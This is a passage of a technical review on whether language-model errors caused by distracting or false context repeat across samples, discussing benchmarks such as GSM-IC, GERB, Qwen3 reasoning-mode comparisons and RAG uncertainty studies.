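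These are single greedy answers to three different prompts, so they do not show how 20 samples of one prompt would vary. In another published example, the model gave the same wrong answer with all three kinds of prompt. Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. The added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10, and the model subtracted it each time and answered $66. There is one obvious way to misuse an expense in a problem about a bank balance, as there is with the five smaller kiwis but not with a neighbor's shampoo.

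Sentences on the topic of the problem generally did more harm, with greedy chain-of-thought accuracy at 63.1%, compared with 80.7% for off-topic sentences. The size of the added number mattered much less. Accuracy was 70.2% when it was similar to the numbers in the problem and 74.6% when it was not. On-topic sentences may also concentrate errors more, but greedy accuracy does not measure this.

GSM-IC no longer challenges strong models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, remain highly accurate on it. The GSM-IC results therefore describe how a 2022 model failed on easy problems, and testing current models requires harder ones.

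### Stable answers to graduate economics problems

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used a much harder test and found different results. Akimitsu gave 38 models the 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems in GERB (Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark). Each problem has one verified answer and two versions, one of which includes a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the way to reach it. Akimitsu posed both versions with and without a request for an explanation. Each model answered each of these four variants five times, in separate calls at temperature zero, which produced 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample and agreed on 97.6% of it.

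The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Akimitsu measured stability as (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times a model's answer changed over the five calls, so a model that never changes its answer scores 1.

| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with passage | Stability, clean | Stability, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 0.552 | 0.436 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
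| Explanation requested | 0.622 | 0.491 | 0.878 | 0.869 |

Accuracy fell by 11.6 points in one row and 13.1 in the other, while stability changed by less than 0.01 in both. Repeating the call to check an answer would have shown no more disagreement than on a clean problem.

Stability differs from sampling agreement. A model that switches to a new answer once and keeps it has a stability score of 0.8 no matter when it switches, but its sampling agreement is 0.8 if it switches after the first call and 0.6 if it switches after the third.

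The averages also pool right and wrong answers, although only the stability of the wrong ones shows whether errors are concentrated. They still set a lower limit on that stability. When no explanation was requested, 43.6% of the answers to distracted problems were right. Even if all of these had a stability of 1, the wrong answers must have averaged at least (0.867 − 0.436)/0.564 = 0.76 for the overall average to be 0.867. When an explanation was requested, the limit is 0.74. On problems with the passage, then, wrong answers came from sets of five calls in which the answer changed at most a little more than once on average.

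But this kind of stability is easy to achieve at temperature zero, because greedy decoding can keep returning the same answer even when it is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. GERB shows that repeated calls at temperature zero fail to expose many of these errors. It does not show whether samples at temperature 1, which semantic entropy uses, would have scattered.

The temperature setting also had no effect on some models. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support it, and DeepSeek R1 accepts but ignores it. In pilot runs, R1's answer changed in about one in five sets of repeated calls.

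This complicates GERB's comparison of models with and without reasoning. Akimitsu sorted the models by whether they produce separate reasoning before the visible answer. Seventeen do so by default, sixteen can but did not in these calls, and five have no such mode. The passage lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for the default reasoners, 12.8 for the optional reasoners and 13.9 for the models with no reasoning mode. The differences between the groups are well within statistical noise (p = 0.67).

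The effect on stability did depend on the type of model (p = 0.003). The passage lowered stability by 0.015 for the default reasoners, and raised it by about 0.009 for the optional reasoners and 0.017 for the models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models with no reasoning mode repeatedly give the same wrong answer, while reasoning models give varying answers.

The data support this only weakly. A fall of 0.015 amounts to one extra change of answer in about 13 sets of five calls. Only five models have no reasoning mode, and they come from two families, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.0. The averages pool right and wrong answers, so a rise in stability need not come from the wrong ones. At least two of the default reasoners, GPT-5.5 and R1, also ignored the temperature setting, so their five calls were ordinary random samples, while the models with no reasoning mode answered almost greedily.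 If the passage spread out the answer probabilities of both kinds of model equally, the randomly sampled models would change their answers more often than the near-greedy ones, which would mostly give the same answer each time.

Akimitsu also asked the models, in separate calls, to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The passage lowered the average rating by 0.18 points (p = 0.071, 95% interval about −0.38 to +0.02), so the true effect could be zero. The phrase "more confident" in the paper's title is based on this result and overstates it. Even a clear effect would show only that the problems looked easier to the models before they started, not that the models were more confident in their finished answers.

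The ratings were also a poor guide to where accuracy would fall most. It fell by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems the models had rated easiest, and by 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. A minor part of this gap arises because the models never solved 42% of the hardest-rated cases even in the clean version, against 14% of the easiest-rated, so accuracy on those cases could not fall. When Akimitsu excluded them, the link between rating and damage weakened by only about a quarter, though it was no longer significant at the 5% level.

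The text of the responses did not reveal the errors either. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 84.6% of responses with the passage and 85.9% without it. The models also used about as many tokens as on the clean problems and answered about 12% faster.

GERB is a single-author preprint, and its problems are private to keep them out of training data. Other researchers have to request them before they can check whether each passage leaves the answer unchanged.

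### Benchmarks that measure accuracy

In the best-known result on math distractors, still that of GSM-NoOp, the 2024 set that contains the kiwi problem, the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by over 65%. But a drop in accuracy does not show whether the wrong answers agree.

A later reanalysis gives some reason for caution about the GSM-Symbolic paper, in which GSM-NoOp appeared. In the paper's main experiment, accuracy fell when the names and numbers in problems were changed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) tested this on 20 models and found a statistically significant effect for only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. The criticism about larger numbers doesn't apply to the remarks in GSM-NoOp, and chance is unlikely to explain a 65% loss, but smaller losses on GSM-NoOp should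 get the same statistical scrutiny.

Distractors also lower accuracy on newer benchmarks. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to math problems in Bangla, and a small Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, even though they wrote about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities that belonged to someone other than the person in the question, like the rent of Lucy's mother. *BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) found that added information also misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two most accurate of the five models it tested on Bangla school problems.

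*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) built problems with a controlled number of reasoning steps and distractors. The error rate grew roughly as a power of the number of distractors, and the exponent was larger for problems that needed more steps. The distractors affected both the choice of steps and the arithmetic within them. Under repeated sampling, solutions that include the same unnecessary step can agree on a wrong answer, whereas arithmetic slips should usually lead to different numbers. An accuracy figure does not separate these two kinds of error.

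### What repeated answers add

In some newer tests, models answer each question several times, which allows conclusions about agreement even where only the share of correct answers is published. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial counting questions whose answer is always 2, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They added one to five distractors full of numbers, such as statements about probabilities, to each question. In one experiment, they sampled five responses per question without prescribing how long the model should reason, then ranked the responses by length.

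With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's shortest responses were right on about 70% of the questions and its longest on about 30%. So on at least 40% of the questions, the shortest response was right and the longest was wrong, which means the five samples disagreed. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% for its shortest responses to 85–90% for its longest. Since its shortest response was almost always right, its samples can rarely have all agreed on a wrong answer. Checking whether the samples agreed would therefore have given a useful warning for both models here.

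Gema and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found a pattern that could explain the disagreement. The models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. So whether a response is right may depend on where the reasoning happens to stop. The accuracy figures don't show whether the wrong responses agreed with each other.

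In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested distractor text with no content for a model to misuse. They put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before each question and collected 20 answers with this text and 20 without it, at temperature 1. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on average, but there were larger changes in both directions on individual questions. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, accuracy fell by 26.2 points after a correction for sampling noise. The most sensitive model, Mistral Large 3, lost 47.3 points on its worst-affected tenth.

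These figures limit how many concentrated errors the random words can have created. If a question goes from almost always right to almost always wrong, its accuracy falls by about 90 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 26.2 points in the worst tenth, so this can have happened on at most about 3% of all questions. The same calculation gives a limit of about 5% for Mistral Large 3. The result is consistent with text that only lengthens the prompt.

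Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions where accuracy had changed by more than 20%. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were calculation errors, such as miscounts and arithmetic mistakes. But a multiple-choice question has few options, so even unrelated mistakes can lead to the same one. Answer format seems to matter without distractors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that confident errors on AIME, a competition with integer answers, often varied between runs, while some on the multiple-choice set GPQA repeated the same option.

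Adding the random words tended to change accuracy more on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without them. The correlation was modest (a rank correlation of 0.21, with uncertainty and accuracy change measured on separate samples), and the uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) also suggests that distracted models sometimes show uncertainty when they fail. It tracked the entropy of next-token probabilities as the number of distractors rose from zero to ten, using "hard negatives", text that closely resembles useful information. Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors, but this may not reflect uncertainty about the answer. The score uses the ten tokens with the highest entropy in each response, so it can rise with length alone, because a longer response has more tokens to pick from. Models in the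 same study did reason at greater length when the distractors were more similar to the relevant material. A model can also be uncertain about the wording of many steps and still reach the same final number every time.

### When the prompt suggests a wrong answer

Distractors that name an answer have a different effect from stray facts. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 two- and three-dimensional geometry problems with numeric answers, and sampled 50 responses to each. In one condition, the user added a sentence like "I think the correct answer is ...", followed by a wrong number. In another, the wrong number appeared as the model's own reply earlier in the conversation. The models tended to repeat the wrong answer, and math performance dropped by 38%.

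The interpretation of this result depends on how Nam and colleagues chose the wrong number. Where a model had made mistakes without a suggestion, they suggested its most common wrong answer, so some of the repeated answers would have occurred anyway. Where a model had solved a problem every time, they suggested a random whole number between 0 and 100. The model had never given that number without the suggestion, so if the number then appeared in the responses, the suggestion probably caused it.

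Of the math tests described here, this one comes closest to distractors concentrating the answers. As the number of earlier replies containing the mistake rose from one to five, performance across the tests fell by at least another 14%.

However, the temperature was only 0.1, which exaggerates agreement. If we treat the final answer as a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.5 to about 0.90 when the correct answer starts at 0.4 and a third answer at 0.1. A slight preference for the suggested number would look like near-certainty. We also can't tell from the fall in accuracy how many of the 50 responses matched the suggestion. To find out how confident such errors would appear under self-consistency or semantic entropy, one would have to repeat the experiment at the temperatures those methods use, 0.5 to 1, and count each wrong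 answer separately.

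## Whether reasoning models repeat their wrong answers more

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes than models that answer directly, but their mistakes may be more alike. Overall agreement among sampled answers can't show this, because it also counts correct answers.

Asaad Althoubi compares only the wrong answers in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

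C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

summed over the different wrong answers. Suppose a model answers the kiwi problem eight times, with 190 (the correct answer) twice, 185 four times, and 146 and 195 once each. Six answers are wrong, so C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six had been 185, the index would be 1, and if all six had differed, it would be 0.

Whether identical wrong answers win the vote also depends on how many there are. If a model gives the correct answer, 190, six times and 185 twice, its index is 1, but the vote still returns 190. A high index alone therefore does not show a concentrated error.

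### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training data and often in size, and Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors stay as common or become more common as models grow. Qwen3 allows a comparison without these differences because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. Althoubi tested its 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with two Olmo-3 models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that do not. This makes eight models if each Qwen3 mode is counted separately, and each answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples.

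Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) are competition math with open-ended answers. The other two are multiple choice. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has questions with up to ten. The table gives each mode's average collision index, first for all problems on which that mode produced at least two wrong answers, and then for matched problems, on which both modes did.

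| Benchmark and model size | All problems, off | All problems, on | Matched problems | Matched, off | Matched, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 21 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 19 | 0.297 | 0.453 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 28 | 0.130 | 0.263 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 28 | 0.099 | 0.193 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 12 | 0.139 | 0.274 |
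| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 7 | too few | too few |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 94 | 0.642 | 0.771 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 77 | 0.649 | 0.746 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 60 | 0.620 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 47 | 0.678 | 0.766 |

Collision was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Matching was necessary because reasoning leaves far fewer problems to average over. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with reasoning on. Suppose those 25 were among the 117 and had a collision of 0.51 in either mode, while the other 92 had a collision of 0.34. Reasoning would then raise the average from 0.38 to 0.51 by solving the other 92, without making any wrong answers more alike.

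On the matched problems, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. The median increase was 0.124, compared with 0.133 before matching, so selection explains little of the effect overall. For the 8B model on MATH-500, selection explains about a third.

All nine matched comparisons show an increase, and that consistency is better evidence than any single figure. Only three of the increases have a 95% interval that excludes zero (the paper reports four, but its table shows three), and all three are on multiple-choice questions. The nine comparisons are also not independent, because they come from one model family and both sizes answered the same problems. The other models fit the pattern. On MATH-500, the four reasoning models had indices between 0.480 and 0.707, and the four without reasoning had indices between 0.297 and 0.441.

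Answer format seems to matter more than reasoning. On AIME, two wrong answers from the 32B model differed about four times in five even with reasoning on, so low agreement should still reveal many of its errors. On GPQA, the index was already above 0.6 with reasoning off, compared with the 0.33 that random choice among three wrong options would give.

Althoubi also counts distinct answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because the share of wrong samples also fell from 16% to 4% with reasoning on, and fewer wrong samples tend to include fewer distinct answers.

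A preference for certain option positions can also produce agreement on multiple-choice questions. When Kaihua Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the majority-vote accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%. Althoubi argues that such a preference can't explain the higher collision, since the weights are the same in both modes. Using the same weights rules out a difference between two models' preferences, but reasoning might still change how often one model falls back on a preferred position.

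### Why voting did not get worse overall

If reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, voting should help reasoning models less than others. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight gave reasoning models 25.0% of their possible improvement in accuracy and other models 24.9%. The reasoning models gained fewer percentage points (1.1, compared with 3.5 for the others), but they were already right about 95% of the time or more, so they had little left to gain.

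Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which Qwen3's wrong answers could affect the vote. When most samples were correct, the vote failed on at most 0.2% of problems in these tests, so how the errors are spread matters only when fewer than half of the samples are correct. Reasoning reduced the average share of problems below that threshold from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.4 for the 8B model on GPQA to 6.5 for the 32B model on AMC.

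Within that smaller group, the vote does seem to fail more often when the wrong answers are more alike. When only one to three of eight samples are correct, the vote can succeed only if the wrong answers are split. At 8B, it succeeded on 6.7% of these problems with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. At 32B, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but a test across all eight models was inconclusive (p = 0.10), and Althoubi treats the result as support rather than confirmation.

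Agreement became a slightly worse confidence score with reasoning on. Its AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918 at 8B and from 0.956 to 0.939 at 32B. Pooled over the other four benchmarks, it fell by about 0.06 at both sizes. It fell sharply on MMLU-Pro (from 0.852 to 0.723 at 8B) but barely changed on GPQA. The model made fewer errors with reasoning on, but on some questions the remaining errors were harder to detect.

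Lucky guesses also limit what agreement can achieve on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, and no score based on its own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA, a is 0.386 and c is 0.25, which gives K = 0.18 and an AUROC ceiling of 0.735. The observed AUROC of 0.605 is poor, but it should be judged against that ceiling rather than 1.

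### Whether confidence scores can correct the vote

If six of eight samples share a wrong answer and the other two are correct, a weighted vote returns the correct answer only if the two correct samples have, on average, more than three times the weight of the six wrong ones. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. None beat plain majority voting by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

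The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases and was right in 56.3% of the rest. Because the two votes differed so rarely, the tests could easily miss a small improvement, but the average improvement must be less than one percentage point.

One reason may be that by the time a sample states its answer, the model gives that answer a probability close to 1, even when other samples reach different answers. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training, on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and measured the gap in log-probability between the chosen option letter and the next most likely letter. On 69 held-out questions, even the samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median gap of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one.

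Across all questions, the gap exceeded 10 nats for 82.0% of the correct samples and 76.2% of the wrong ones, so it gives some information about which questions the model gets right. A weighted vote needs the gap to differ between correct and wrong samples for the same question, but Bahuguna detected no such difference (−1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +2.2). This is probably because the solution settles the answer before the model writes the letter.

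In Althoubi's study, a linear formula predicted correctness from six scores, including agreement, response length and the answer's log-probability. For the 8B model, a higher log-probability counted toward correctness with reasoning off (weight +0.129) but against it with reasoning on (−0.176). For the 32B model, it counted against correctness in both modes (−0.080 and −0.379).

These weights come from a single fit per model, without error margins, and describe the effect of log-probability when the other five scores stay the same. They don't show that log-probability alone would rank wrong answers above right ones.

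Agreement had the largest weight in every model. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, combining all six scores was no better than agreement alone. The entropy of the eight final answers, which resembles count-based semantic entropy, had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879, depending on the model. The entropy of the answer's tokens reached only 0.453 to 0.621. Response length predicted correctness well on competition math (0.757 to 0.965), where longer responses were more often wrong, but much less well on multiple-choice questions (0.521 to 0.798).

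*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often stated confidence above 85% for wrong answers, and that longer reasoning made them more overconfident.

### Agreement and correctness in other studies

Models without reasoning training can also agree strongly on wrong answers. Ding's data include 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models on GPQA and AIME, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement among samples correlated weakly to moderately with whether the majority answer was right (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results.

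Ding also found that step-by-step solutions can make high agreement more reliable. When GPT-4.1 mini answered GPQA questions directly, 39% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 28% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A 48-question check covered three Claude models that reason internally. High-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. These figures are rough, since each question had only ten samples and the temperature could not be controlled, but they give no reason to expect the same error rate for all reasoning models.

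Bahuguna's results are worse. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the GPQA questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because it improved a lot on a few questions. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, whose accuracy was close to chance, the figure was 28.6%.

Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement fails, and Althoubi proposes that reasoning causes the failure by concentrating errors on the same wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also fails for Bahuguna's two models, and neither has reasoning training. The Qwen3 results are better read as evidence that reasoning strengthens an existing tendency.

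Reasoning training may make models repeat wrong answers more by narrowing the steps they take. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions and merged steps with the same meaning into trees. At each branch, they measured how strongly a model favored one continuation over another. Models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check, showed stronger preferences than models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. This held for steps that differed in meaning as well as in wording.

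These trees contain no wrong solutions, and both kinds of model are reasoning models, so the result does not show that reasoning models repeat wrong final answers more often. Saha and colleagues also report that the reinforcement-trained models recovered better from distracting steps in a solution. Such training could therefore reduce the share of solutions that a distractor makes wrong, while making the remaining wrong solutions more alike.

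### What changes when the prompt contains a distractor

Althoubi's results don't necessarily conflict with Akimitsu's GERB tests, because the two studies test different things. Althoubi switches reasoning on and off while keeping the model's weights fixed, on problems without added distractors. Akimitsu compares a distractor's effect across different models at temperature zero. In those tests, an irrelevant passage made reasoning models slightly less stable and models without a reasoning mode slightly more stable.

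Both results can be true at once. Suppose a reasoning model has a collision index of 0.50 on clean problems and 0.47 with a distractor, while a model without reasoning has 0.38 and 0.41. The reasoning model's errors are more alike in both conditions, even though the distractor makes them slightly less alike and makes the other model's errors more alike. These numbers are invented because neither study measures collision among errors caused by a distractor.

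A test on financial exam questions comes closer but still doesn't isolate such errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, changed each question in ten ways, with three variants of each change, and compared the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 across the variants. They found that 60% of all errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those, the wrong answer was identical across all variants.

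When irrelevant text was inserted, GPT-5.5 gave consistent wrong answers in 9.65% of cases, its highest rate for any of the ten changes, and Claude did so in 7.83%. However, the consistency score includes the answer to the unchanged question. A model that is wrong only when the irrelevant text is present would usually have a low consistency score, so most of these errors probably occurred without it too.

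One could measure the missing quantity by running a model such as Qwen3 in both thinking and non-thinking modes on the same problems, with and without a distractor, at a temperature of 0.5 to 1. The next step would be to calculate the collision index only for problems that both modes usually solve without the distractor and each answer wrongly at least twice with it. The results would also have to include the number of wrong samples, since reasoning could make errors both rarer and more alike.

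## Question answering: false passages and irrelevant passages

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. RAG gives a model facts it may not have learned in training, but it can also introduce distractors. False passages should concentrate errors more than random ones, because a false passage supplies a wrong answer and a random one usually supplies none. The tests mostly support this, although irrelevant documents also made one model's answers much more alike.

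### Fifteen answers with a false passage

The most direct test of false passages is in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* by Tianyi Zhou, Johanne Medina and Sanjay Chawla. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which often requires combining facts from several articles, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They posed each question with no passage, with a correct supporting passage, and with a plausible false passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. To get the false passages, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the question and the correct answer, and asked for a short made-up context that leads to a wrong answer that seems right.

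Three models (Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered each question 15 times per condition, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. The share of correct samples per question clustered near 1 with the correct passage and near zero with the false passage. Without a passage, it varied more across questions. By contrast, when GSM-IC added irrelevant sentences, at least one of 20 samples was correct on almost every problem.

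When the share is near zero, the samples likely agree, since each false passage points to a particular wrong answer. But the share does not prove agreement, and Zhou and colleagues do not count the distinct wrong answers. Some samples may have contained no false answer. The extended version of the paper includes a prompt that tells the model to say it doesn't know if the sources lack the information, and such a reply would probably count as incorrect too.

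To find errors that the false passage caused, the researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly in more than 60% of samples without a passage and in fewer than 40% with the false passage. A useful uncertainty score should rise on these questions. Instead, the score's distribution narrowed for all three models, and for Qwen and Gemma it also shifted toward lower uncertainty. Fanar's average changed modestly.

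Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on Natural Questions with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, whose uncertainty stayed about the same. They suggest this model is better calibrated. But uncertainty that stays the same while the answers go from mostly right to mostly wrong doesn't help detect the errors either.

Uncertainty also fell when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones. The score therefore seems to reflect whether the prompt supplies an answer more than whether that answer is true.

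### Treating logits as evidence

Zhou and colleagues calculate the uncertainty score in this test from the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, rather than from agreement between samples. They treat the K largest logits, a₁ to a_K, as amounts of evidence for the corresponding tokens. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how precisely the evidence determines a set of probabilities. For example, drawing 6 red and 4 blue balls from an urn suggests the same proportions as drawing 600 and 400, but the larger sample leaves less doubt about them.

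With a₀ as the sum of the K logits, the method calculates two kinds of uncertainty for each token:

aleatoric uncertainty = −Σ (aₖ/a₀) × (ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1))

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1).

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore close to the entropy of the shares aₖ/a₀ and is high when the evidence is evenly divided. Epistemic uncertainty is low when the total evidence is large, however it is divided. The results above use epistemic uncertainty, averaged over the ten tokens in each answer where it is lowest.

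The paper illustrates the idea by asking Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States is. Without context, the top logit is 30.62, for "Joe", the start of an answer that was correct at training time. When the context falsely states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the top logit is 45.28, for "Ol", the start of "Oliver". A neutral context that names nobody lowers the top logit to 23.25, and the model replies that it doesn't know. Calculated from the five logits shown for each case, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.045 without context, 0.033 with the false claim and 0.051 with the neutral context.

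Ordinary sampling would also suggest high confidence here. Among the five tokens shown, "Joe" has a probability of about 98% at temperature 1, and "Ol" has more than 99.999%. Nearly every sample from a given prompt would therefore start with the same token, with or without the false claim.

Epistemic uncertainty can fall without samples agreeing more often, so a low value is not evidence that they agree. Sampling probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all five logits in the case without context would leave those probabilities unchanged but lower the epistemic uncertainty from 0.045 to 0.031.

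Averaging over the ten least uncertain tokens can also hide uncertainty about the answer. For instance, once a model has written "Ol", the rest of "Oliver" is almost certain, even if the model could easily have chosen another name. Zhou and colleagues chose this average because it was more indicative than the several alternatives they tried, so the published curves may show a clearer pattern than other versions of the score would.

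The best evidence for concentrated errors in this study is therefore the share of correct samples, which shows that, for many questions, nearly all the answers were wrong. Counting how many of the 15 answers to each question had the same meaning would show whether the errors were concentrated, and the researchers already have the samples to do this.

### A classifier trained on hidden states

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token, can be used to detect errors that uncertainty scores miss. They trained a logistic regression classifier, called a probe, to predict from these vectors whether an answer is correct. One version uses the vector of the answer's last token, and another averages the vectors of several tokens. The table gives AUROC for Fanar, Qwen and Gemma, in that order. LogTokU multiplies the two kinds of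 uncertainty for each token and averages the result over the ten least reliable tokens.

| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.597, 0.591, 0.545 | 0.774, 0.774, 0.806 | 0.757, 0.635, 0.683 |
| P(True) | 0.530, 0.537, 0.598 | 0.672, 0.736, 0.631 | 0.635, 0.664, 0.779 |
| LogTokU | 0.541, 0.642, 0.790 | 0.683, 0.773, 0.611 | 0.666, 0.565, 0.791 |
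| Probe, last token | 0.706, 0.794, 0.728 | 0.739, 0.812, 0.810 | 0.790, 0.703, 0.834 |
| Probe, several tokens | 0.734, 0.761, 0.733 | 0.765, 0.786, 0.818 | 0.833, 0.699, 0.786 |

One of these values is doubtful because the conference paper gives LogTokU an AUROC of 0.790 for Gemma on TruthfulQA, but the extended version gives 0.489.

Each probe averages 0.77 over the nine results, compared with 0.68 for log-probability and 0.64 for P(True). The advantage is largest on TruthfulQA, where confident errors are common, and small or absent on TriviaQA. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about confident errors that the output probabilities lack.

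However, the table does not cover the questions with false passages. The abstract says that the probes capture how context changes behavior, but no published score shows that they can detect errors caused by false passages. A probe also has to be trained on answers known to be right or wrong, and one trained on ordinary mistakes might not recognize a mistake copied from a passage.

### Adding random documents

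Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, tested irrelevant documents. They converted eight datasets to multiple-choice questions and compared eight retrieval methods, nearly all with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. They measured certainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible options instead of a single answer:

1. Convert the logits of the option letters to probabilities that sum to one.
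2. For calibration questions with known answers, score the correct option. One scoring rule takes one minus its probability, and another adds up its probability and those of all options ranked above it.
3. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For each new question, keep every option whose score is within the threshold.

The model appears less certain when more options remain. If the threshold under the first rule is 0.85, for example, an option needs a probability of at least 0.15 to remain, so a question with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has a set of two. Nguyen and colleagues average the set size over all test questions and both scoring rules.

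The noise test added ten random documents from the database to the ten that each method retrieved. The table shows accuracy followed by average set size for the simplest method, which retrieves once and then answers. In ODEX, the answer is missing Python code; in LCA, it is the message that describes a code change; and in DialFact, it is a verdict on a claim made in conversation.

| Task | No documents | Retrieved documents | Retrieved and random documents |
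|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX | 0.88; 1.66 | 0.86; 1.69 | 0.85; 1.64 |
| LCA | 0.21; 4.64 | 0.76; 2.46 | 0.22; 4.47 |
| DialFact | 0.47; 2.55 | 0.72; 2.05 | 0.47; 2.36 |

The random documents barely affected results on ODEX, where the model already did well without any documents. On LCA and DialFact, accuracy fell and the sets grew. Someone monitoring average set size would have noticed a problem, whereas the uncertainty in the false-passage test did not indicate one.

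The warning looks weaker when the baseline is the model's answers without documents. On DialFact, accuracy was 0.47 in both cases, but the set was smaller with the noisy documents (2.36 options instead of 2.55). This may be partly because the sets with noisy documents contained the correct answer slightly less often (90% versus 93%).

Set size depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how it spreads its probabilities. Suppose a model always assigns 0.90 to its top option and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to the other three. The first scoring rule keeps one option if the top option is correct on 95% of the calibration questions, but two if the top option is correct on 50% and the second on 45%. The model's probabilities, and therefore its sampling agreement, are the same in both cases.

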